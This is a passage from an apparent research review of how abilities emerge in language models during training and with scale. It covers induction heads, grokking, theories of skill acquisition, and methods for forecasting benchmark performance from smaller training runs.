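None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a current frontier model. Du's largest run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Meta used for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 in 2024. Zhao's addition and counting models are toy models, and the Qwen runs all began from the same trained network with only its last layers replaced. The Qwen setup may understate the variation between complete runs, since most of each network started out identical, or exaggerate it, since a damaged model had to relearn something from little data.

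Baherwani's study partly fills this gap, because each Pythia model went through full pre-training from its own random start. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. But ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The tasks were also simple, each test used a single prompt, and Baherwani and colleagues say the results may not carry over to larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

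There is a little evidence from larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models benefit from training on artificial data before ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained three seeds with the extra stage and three without. The effect was in the same direction in all three comparisons for every category of downstream task. On a grammar benchmark, it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. Three seeds are enough to show that many scores are fairly stable, but too few to find clusters. An ability that 40% of runs acquire would be missing from all three 22% of the time.

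Small models also fail for reasons other than limited capacity. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried hundreds of combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, on models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With only four combinations per size, they could not see a scaling law. Zhao's group used one learning rate for all sizes on each task, so better tuning might have made some of their small runs succeed. Part of the rise in the success rate could therefore reflect larger models being easier to train.

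Lourie and colleagues still think small experiments are worth running. One run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million, if the data grow with the model. They recommend using the small runs to compare designs on the same data, and warn that small errors grow quickly when anyone extrapolates the loss far beyond the models tested.

Developers train frontier models further after pre-training, so even an accurate forecast of pre-training loss would describe only part of their training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower pre-training loss usually reasoned better after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups, some reasoned worse than models with higher loss.

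The order in which models learn skills may be more consistent from one model to another than the timing. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from four model families on 91 simple tasks. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, and the families were trained on different text. The researchers recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models passed at different times but in a similar order, with copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The agreement disappeared when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed one. All the tasks were also simple enough for a model of about 1 billion parameters to learn eventually, so the results provide little evidence about abilities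 that only the largest models have.

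## How abilities form inside networks, and theories of why scale matters

Training changes a network's parameters in very small steps, so even an ability that appears suddenly has to come from gradual changes. Some researchers have looked inside small networks to watch this happen, and others have proposed theories of why it happens and why size should matter. Most of the direct observations track a single training run over time, while the argument for scaling concerns how larger runs differ from smaller ones.

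### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers at many points in training to look for induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head attends to what followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. This works even for random tokens, so the model is following a procedure and has not just memorised common pairs.

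The procedure takes two attention heads. The first adds to each token some information about the token before it. The second, in a later layer, uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and copies it.

In-context learning means using the earlier part of an input to predict the later part. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

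The two changes might have had a common cause, such as the model learning to use its layers together. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single head could use information about the previous token. One-layer models, which normally never form induction heads, then gained in-context learning, and deeper models gained it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run this removal test on their large models and had only about 15 checkpoints for each, so the evidence for those models is weaker.

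The rise to 0.4 was about the same in all the models with more than one layer, whatever their size. By this measure, in-context learning needs a second layer and a few billion tokens, but not a huge model. The measure is crude, though. Larger models already predict the 50th token better, so an equal further improvement may be harder for them. GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from examples did improve with size, which may be due to other mechanisms.

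The change inside a network may also be less abrupt than it looks from outside. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their contributions added up to a sharp overall change.

### Grokking

Some networks get every training example right early on, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly get those right too. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happened inside a small network that did this.

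The task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, where a sum that passes 112 starts again from zero. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer for 40,000 passes over 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around the 10,000th pass and then rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number into angles, combines the angles for a and b using standard trigonometric identities, and scores each possible answer c with a weighted sum of the terms

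cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so with equal weights the total is 5. For an answer that is one too high or too low, the total is about −2. When the researchers deleted everything except these five frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much higher.

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was already present at earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, and it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs without those frequencies, and it rises as the network stops relying on memory. These measures divided the run into three periods:

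| Passes through the data | Accuracy on new pairs | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Low | It memorised the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | The rotation method formed gradually |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Rose sharply | The memorised answers faded away |

Accuracy jumped only after the rotation method had formed. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, which favours this method because it works with smaller parameters than a memorised list does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. With enough training data, performance on old and new pairs improved together, without a delay.

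Neither measure could have served as a warning, because both depend on knowing the method the network eventually learned. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when such a transition will happen. The training was also very unlike that of a large language model, which is usually trained on most of its text only a few times. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking apply to large-scale pre-training.

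In language models, however, internal changes sometimes come before visible ones. Barez and colleagues describe models trained to fill in missing words, in which some attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before scores on a grammar test improved. When researchers suppressed this attention pattern, the improvement came later.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss curve

If a model learns thousands of skills, it could learn each one suddenly without anyone noticing, since the loss averages over all of them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by splitting the loss in two ways. They followed each example separately, and they divided every change in its loss among the directions in which the parameters had moved. A direction here is a fixed combination of parameter changes. To a first approximation,

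change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved)

They added a correction for curvature, then grouped the examples whose loss changed at similar times in the same direction.

One test used a model with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a one from the previous column. Grouping by ordinary loss identified which digit the model was predicting, but the best group for carrying contained only 51% carries. Splitting the loss by direction raised that to 97%. A 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia gave groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

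This is good evidence that a smooth curve can hide separate episodes of learning, but weaker evidence that the episodes are sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a group as a hidden breakthrough if its fastest acceleration comes, on average, after the overall loss has flattened. Every curve has a point of fastest acceleration, so this criterion tests when a change happened, not how abrupt it was. About 36% of the groups met this criterion, compared with none when the researchers used ordinary loss. For each direction in the addition test, the method discarded nearly half the data because the loss on it had risen.

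Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, found what looked like a phase transition in an even smaller model. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training text), the average length of the model's correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5.

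Hong and Hong also counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio started near 1 and fell, while the ratio for incorrect words started low and rose towards 1. They treat the reversal as a sign that the model's output had reorganised, but rising accuracy alone would produce it. If each word is independently correct with probability q, the count of correct words has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect words. The change in word length is better evidence, although a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, which can make steady progress look abrupt.

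### Why small steps can produce a sudden change

Even a network with two parameters can learn suddenly. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right output is s times the input. With a loss of ½(s − ab)², training changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab grows at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Progress is very slow while u is small, because improving either parameter helps little until the other has grown. With s = 1 and u starting at one millionth, u takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10% of its target but only another 2.2 to reach 90%. A network with a single parameter would reach 10% in about 0.1 units. With three parameters in a row and the same starting product, reaching 10% takes about 98 units, and going from 10% to 90% takes only 2.

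This multiplicative account explains why an ability that needs several parts can appear late and then improve quickly. In this account the learning itself is uneven, so a more gradual metric would not remove the jump. Barez and colleagues report that theoretical studies of larger networks with the same multiplicative structure also find long periods of slow progress followed by rapid drops in loss.

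The account assumes that the parts start out weak and are of little use separately. It also predicts that the ability will appear sooner if one part is supplied ready-made. Induction heads fit this well. The later head has nothing to match until the earlier one passes on information about previous tokens, and when Olsson and colleagues built that information into the architecture, deeper models learned the ability sooner.

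If a skill is relevant to only a fraction p of the training examples, both parameters change at p times the speed, so learning takes 1/p times as long. A network would then learn common skills first and rare ones much later, each after its own delay.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how many sudden changes of this kind could add up to a smooth scaling law. They assume that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or a procedure, and that the model has either learned a piece or not. They also assume that models learn the most useful pieces first, and that usefulness follows a power law. If skill 1 is the most common, a random example requires skill k with probability

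p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each example depends on one skill, and its loss is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The second term comes from the examples that need a skill the model has not learned. Their share shrinks as n^−α, so the reducible loss follows a power law.

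As an example, let α = 1, and suppose that a model learns a skill once its training data contain 100 examples of it.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Share of examples needing an unlearned skill | Skill 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 8.1% | Absent |
| 1 million | 77 | 0.78% | Present |
| 100 million | 779 | 0.078% | Present |

Each hundredfold increase in data cuts the reducible loss by a factor of about ten, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But skill 50 occurs in only about one in 4,100 examples, so a model lacks it completely until it has roughly 411,000 examples. The loss can therefore fall smoothly even when an individual ability appears suddenly.

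Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 added up to an odd or an even number, and some subtasks were much more common than others. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This confirms that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the power law into the data.

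The evidence from real language is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs a single skill. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens need several skills, but they concede that learning could simply be gradual. They had one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

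To estimate how common different skills are, researchers grouped 10,000 tokens according to which parameters would have to change to improve each prediction. One group involved continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The exponent measured for the loss, 0.083, implied a value of −1.08. The method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the measured value is consistent with the implied one, but many other values would be too.

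A stricter test compares the exponents for parameters and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the theory predicts an exponent of α for parameters and α/(α+1) for data, which is always smaller. Hoffmann's group published a parameter exponent of 0.34 in 2022, for which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.28 they reported. But their fit was faulty, and the theory matches the corrected exponents less well. Those are 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, where the theory predicts 0.26 for data.

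*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem. The quantization model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes the Domino model as an alternative. In this model, with optimisers that adapt their step size, the time needed to reach the nth skill is proportional to n, however rare that skill is. The two exponents are then equal, which seems closer to published results, although the paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

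If the quantization model is roughly right, larger runs learn rarer skills, and a skill that is rare in text may still be worth a lot of money. But a developer who wants one particular skill can add more examples of it instead of scaling up. Making skill 50 ten times as common would cut the data needed to learn it by a factor of ten. This only works if the developer knows which skill to look for, while a larger run would learn thousands of rare skills that nobody had listed.

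### Combinations of skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but many tasks need several at once. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal developed a theory of how skills combine in *A theory for emergence of complex skills in language models* (2023). As Michaud and colleagues summarise it, predicting text requires combining several skills from an underlying set. A lower loss then means the model is getting better at combining skills as well as at the separate skills.

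A simplified calculation shows how this could work. If a model misapplies each skill with a small probability ε, it will fail about kε of the time on a task that needs k skills. A larger model that halves ε can therefore combine four skills as reliably as the smaller one combined two. Under the corrected scaling law, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. If ε falls in proportion to the loss, each 50-fold increase in compute would double the number of skills a model can combine at the same reliability.

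Memorisation could not explain success at most of these combinations. With 1,000 skills, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five. Even the 15 trillion tokens used for LLaMA-3 8B contain only 150 billion passages of 100 tokens, so most combinations would never occur in training. The theory therefore predicts that models will succeed at combinations they have never encountered. But the theory assumes that the training text mixes skills more or less at random. If some combinations hardly ever occur in text, a model could be bad at them and still have a low loss.

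In this simplified version, improvement is gradual. An ability would appear to emerge suddenly only if the task needed many skills at once or had a strict scoring rule.

### Percolation

Percolation is the sudden appearance of a large connected group as links form between separate points. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a model of learning based on this idea. The points are concepts or grammatical patterns, and a link means the network can combine two of them. In the model, an ability appears when enough of the relevant points are connected.

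The standard mathematics of random links shows why this can be abrupt. Let c be the average number of links per concept and S the share of concepts in the largest connected group. A concept is outside the group only if none of its links lead there, which has probability e^(−cS) when there are very many concepts. So

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, and above 1 a large group appears.

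| Links per concept (c) | Share in the largest group (S) | Chance that two random concepts are both in it (S²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |

A model could learn links at a steady pace and still be unable to connect most ideas until c passed 1. After that, many abilities that draw on the same concepts would improve together. The transition should also be sharper in systems with more concepts, which gives researchers a way to distinguish percolation from an ordinary steep curve. The theory's weak point is its assumption that a network can use chains of links of any length. Language models often make mistakes on long chains of steps even when they can do each step separately.

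The four theories are compatible with one another, but each makes a prediction that the others do not:

| Theory | Main assumption | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative learning | The parts of an ability are of little use separately | Supplying one part ready-made shortens the delay |
| Quantization | Skills are discrete and independent, and their frequencies follow a power law | A skill's frequency in the training data determines when it appears |
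| Skill combination | Text mixes skills roughly at random | Models succeed at combinations they never met in training |
| Percolation | Links between concepts form roughly at random | Abilities that share concepts appear together once enough links exist |

### Training time and model size

Grokking and the formation of induction heads are changes over training time, though they are often cited as support for the claim that larger models gain sudden abilities. The grokking network stayed the same size throughout, and induction heads formed after about the same number of tokens in models of very different sizes. Kangaslahti's and Hong's studies also each followed small models through training. These results show that gradual training can produce an ability fairly suddenly, but not that a larger model would gain an ability that a smaller one could not.

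In the quantization model, the two kinds of transition are closely related, because more parameters and more training both let a network learn further down the same list of skills. Du's group found that models with equal loss get similar scores, which is consistent with this. But Michaud and colleagues note that larger networks also learn more from the same amount of data, which their theory leaves out.

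The difference matters most when a model shows no sign of an ability. If the model only needs more training, the developer can keep training it, and it will be cheaper to run than a larger one. If it lacks the capacity, more training wastes money. For example, an ordinary one-layer transformer will not form induction heads however long the developer trains it. The developer can't tell which case applies from a flat curve of test scores.

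Variety in the training data can produce a threshold too. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a simplified transformer that learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input. It memorises the training problems if there are only a few different ones, but with enough different problems it learns a method that works on new ones. A developer whose model was stuck below such a threshold would need more varied data, and a larger model trained on the same few problems might only memorise them better.

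### Whether a sudden gain is emergence

Some researchers object to calling any of this emergence. In 2025 David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued from complexity science that a sudden gain in ability is not enough to justify the term. In their field, a system has emergent properties when a simpler, higher-level description can replace the details of its parts. Temperature and pressure, for example, describe a gas without tracking individual molecules.

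By this standard, even a steep rise in benchmark scores cannot establish emergence. The grokking network is a stronger example because a formula with five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in its outputs, although it has more than 200,000 parameters. That would still be true if the network's accuracy had risen slowly.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that the abilities of large networks are genuinely emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from what the individual neurons do. His example is a network that learns to recognise cats. But a fairly small network can learn to do that, and could improve gradually, so emergence in his sense gives no particular reason to expect more from a larger model.

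His claim about derivation is also too strong for small networks. Nanda and colleagues explained their network's behaviour from its parameters, though this took a lot of manual work and the network could only add. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's stricter definition is more useful to developers, because a higher-level description of how abilities form could help predict the next one, which a steep curve alone cannot do.

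## Forecasting abilities from smaller training runs

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. A few developers have tested this kind of prediction directly by writing down a forecast, training the large model and comparing its results with the forecast. Academic groups more often fit a formula without the results of existing large models, then check whether it predicts them. This test is easier to pass because researchers can adjust their method after seeing the results.

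### GPT-4's forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known trial. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted a scaling law to the small models' losses on its internal code, which was not in the training data. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on that code.

OpenAI also forecast part of HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and found that

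−(average log pass rate) ≈ α C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. Suppose k is 0.1 and the small models average −3, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 5%. A thousand times the compute would halve that to −1.5, or about 22%.

The formula fails if a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

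OpenAI forecast how much more reliable GPT-4 would be at problems that small models could already solve occasionally, but it did not forecast the first appearance of an ability. Its measure, the average log pass rate, is also quite different from the score that people usually quote. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its ordinary average is 45.5%, but converting the average log back to a pass rate gives 9.5%.

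OpenAI forecast the loss shortly after the GPT-4 run began and registered the coding forecasts before the run ended. It used no partial results from the run, so these were real forecasts, but outsiders saw them only afterwards.

On Hindsight Neglect, a task from the inverse-scaling contest, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The task is to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the solved examples in the prompt are misleading, because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. The model then has to judge a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds, such as one with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 that happens to win. The right answer is no, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes will say yes.

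OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before starting future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

### Fine-tuning as an early signal

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case, in which every available model scores near chance. A model that fails a task when prompted may succeed after fine-tuning on examples of it. With more examples, even weaker models succeed. Snell and colleagues used this trend to estimate when a model would succeed from a prompt alone.

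They started with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an openly released model, at 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on different numbers of examples and compared its score with its pre-training loss L. For each number of examples, the score stayed flat until the loss fell to some level E and then rose, which they described with

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the flat score and A is the slope after the bend. The position of the bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

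E(D) = k (log D)^α + c

They call this an emergence law. They fitted all the constants together, then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. In an invented case with k = 0.05, α = 1 and c = 1.75, the law gives:

| Examples of the task | Loss at which scores start to rise |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.21 |
| 1,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.10 |
| 100 (fine-tuning) | 1.98 |
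| 5 (in the prompt) | 1.83 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could observe the first three bends and forecast the fourth.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday life) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and used models of 7 and 13 billion to find where the bend really was. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method still worked:

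| Benchmark | Compute of the first model past the bend, relative to the largest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a large difference in compute. Under either version of the Chinchilla formula, a developer who has reached the loss expected at 10^22 FLOP would need five to eight times as much compute to lower it by another 0.1 nats. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than how far ahead it predicted. Most errors were well below the 0.1-nat limit, but on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

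The researchers also tried to forecast success on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16% of problems. They estimated that a LLaMA 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to succeed, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody has been able to check the estimate.

A more practical use of the method is choosing training data. OpenLLaMA's second version differed from the first only in its data, and the method correctly predicted from small checkpoints that the second version would start to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

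The method works only because fine-tuning gives small models some of the ability, which weakens the claim that the ability requires scale. A customer who cares about one task might be satisfied with the fine-tuned small model. For a dangerous ability, a forecast based on prompting could also be too late, since someone might fine-tune a weaker model to do the same thing first.

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend. It might speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability the network already had. They expect the method to work less well on tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents, because fine-tuning on limited data often fails to improve a model broadly.

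### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores stay flat until the loss falls below a threshold, but accuracy can be hard to forecast even after that point. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this difficulty through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

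The model first gives the right option some probability among all the text it could produce. The tester then divides this by the total probability of the options on offer. Finally, the tester marks the answer correct if the right option has the highest share. An invented question with four options shows how the steps can reverse an improvement:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.10 | 0.30 |
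| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Right option's share of the four | 50% | 37.5% |
| Marked correct? | Yes | No |

The larger model gives the right option three times the probability that the smaller model does, but it still gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option rose even more. To forecast a model's accuracy, researchers therefore also have to predict the probabilities it gives to the wrong options.

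Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the model's score and training compute, where 1 is a perfect match. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when the right answer's probability was divided by the total probability of all the answer options, and it fell further when the score was accuracy.

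Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore the lost correlation. Schaeffer's group had used the Brier score in 2023 to make jumps in performance disappear, but it is still a poor basis for a forecast.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either, because the result on each question depends on whether one particular wrong option beats the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question. They found that right and wrong options usually gain probability together as compute grows. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They also did not show that such trends would extrapolate.

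### How many tasks follow a simple trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which another group had tested its own models. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores closely follow a straight line once the loss had been suitably transformed. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or improved suddenly.

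The 39% describes how well a line fits existing models, not how often forecasts succeed. It also does not mean that 61% of abilities are emergent, since breakthroughs were only one of the irregular types. Some of the irregularity came from the choice of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend across one group of models with similar losses, but a clearer trend across another group with a wider range of losses.

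The trend on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one group's results but followed a clean line in another's, though the first group had offered fewer answer choices. Results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On a reading comprehension test, one training dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A trend found by one laboratory may therefore not hold in another with a slightly different set-up.

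*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2026) reports more optimistic results. It found that a formula with two constants describes accuracy well as a function of training compute if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. The tests included models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Fixing the ratio of tokens to parameters removes one source of variation, which may explain part of the disagreement. However, a developer who changes the ratio between runs cannot rely on the same formula.

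Average performance across tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, especially in small models, and that the loss per byte on the answers usually follows a smoother trend. A developer, like Ganguli's search company, may need only the average, but a customer cannot use it to tell whether the next model can do a particular job.

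### Scaling laws from very small models

Forecasts of loss also depend on how well the small models were trained. Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. The law's accuracy depended on how many combinations of training settings, or hyperparameters, they tried.

| Hyperparameter settings tried at each size | Result |
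|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A visible law that extrapolated poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

If researchers try only a few settings, the best small model they find may be far from the best possible one, and the errors differ from size to size. A wider search, with 256 runs at each of the four sizes, takes about a third of the compute of a single run at 1 billion parameters if training data grow in proportion to parameters.

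Researchers have argued over which parameters to count when fitting a scaling law, but every definition that Lourie and colleagues tried gave a reasonable law. That choice mattered less than gradually lowering the learning rate during training, which cut the squared error on the test model by 98%.

The test model had eight times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used about 60 times the compute. Extrapolating much further was unreliable. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs gave similar predictions near the data but diverged at larger scales, because their estimates of the irreducible loss were very different.

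A comparison of two transformer designs shows how this could mislead a developer. The designs, pre-norm and post-norm, differ in where the network rescales its internal signals. Pre-norm did better at every size tested. When the researchers let each design have its own irreducible loss, the formula predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm. When they required both to have the same irreducible loss, it predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. A developer could therefore use the same runs to justify either design for a much larger model, depending on which assumption they made.

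Even an accurate scaling law of this kind predicts loss, not abilities, so it can show which of two model designs is more useful only if both use the same training data.

### Later trials with published models

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has published forecasts for larger runs. Its Delphi series contains models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description released with one of these models, a forecast registered in advance was within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss and used 300 times less compute than training that model.

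A second registered forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active on any token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports a forecast loss of 2.252. The finished model had a lower loss, so the forecast was too pessimistic.

Forecasting Delphi's test scores was harder because models below about 10^21 FLOP stayed near chance. Marin first used compute to predict a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer, then converted this into accuracy with a curve fitted to models from other developers. Meta used a similar two-step approach for Llama 3, as Lourie, Hu and Cho note. Fitting the curve requires models that can already do the task, and a developer at the frontier may not have any.

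Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got measurable scores from models that otherwise score near zero by giving them help, such as the start of a worked solution or a full solution with some of the words hidden. Without help, Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP solved at most 2% of GSM8K problems. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards solved more than 7%.

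Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. The researchers described both with one formula:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l) · σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

H is the amount of help and C is compute. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, l and u are its adjusted lower and upper limits, and F is a minimum score. The other constants are fitted. To make a forecast, researchers fit the formula to small models with different amounts of help, then set H to zero and C to the large run's compute.

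For example, suppose revealing another tenth of the solution helps as much as tripling the compute. A small model given half the solution would then score about as well as an unaided model with 3^5, or 243, times the compute. The small model's score therefore provides evidence about the large model before anyone trains it.

The most successful version let a stronger model that could see the solution influence each token. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, it predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within three percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, and including models up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

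Across several model families and three benchmarks, forecasts with hints had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard curve. The standard curve was a weak baseline, though, because almost any S-shaped curve fits a few scores near zero. For one family, it predicted nearly 100% on competition mathematics when the true score was 12%.

Random variation between runs also affected forecast accuracy. In the test with the stronger model, the average error was 10.2 points with only the original runs, which had one seed at nearly every compute budget, and 3.3 points with several seeds at most budgets. Zhao's experiments with hundreds of seeds give a reason to expect this, since one small model with an unlucky seed can distort the whole curve.

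Van Adrichem and colleagues made these forecasts for models that already existed. Their main results leave out model families in which every model scored zero, so they are less informative about false alarms, where the formula predicts an ability that never appears. The method also needs worked solutions, which may not exist for problems that current models can't solve.

### Signals inside a solution and inside a network

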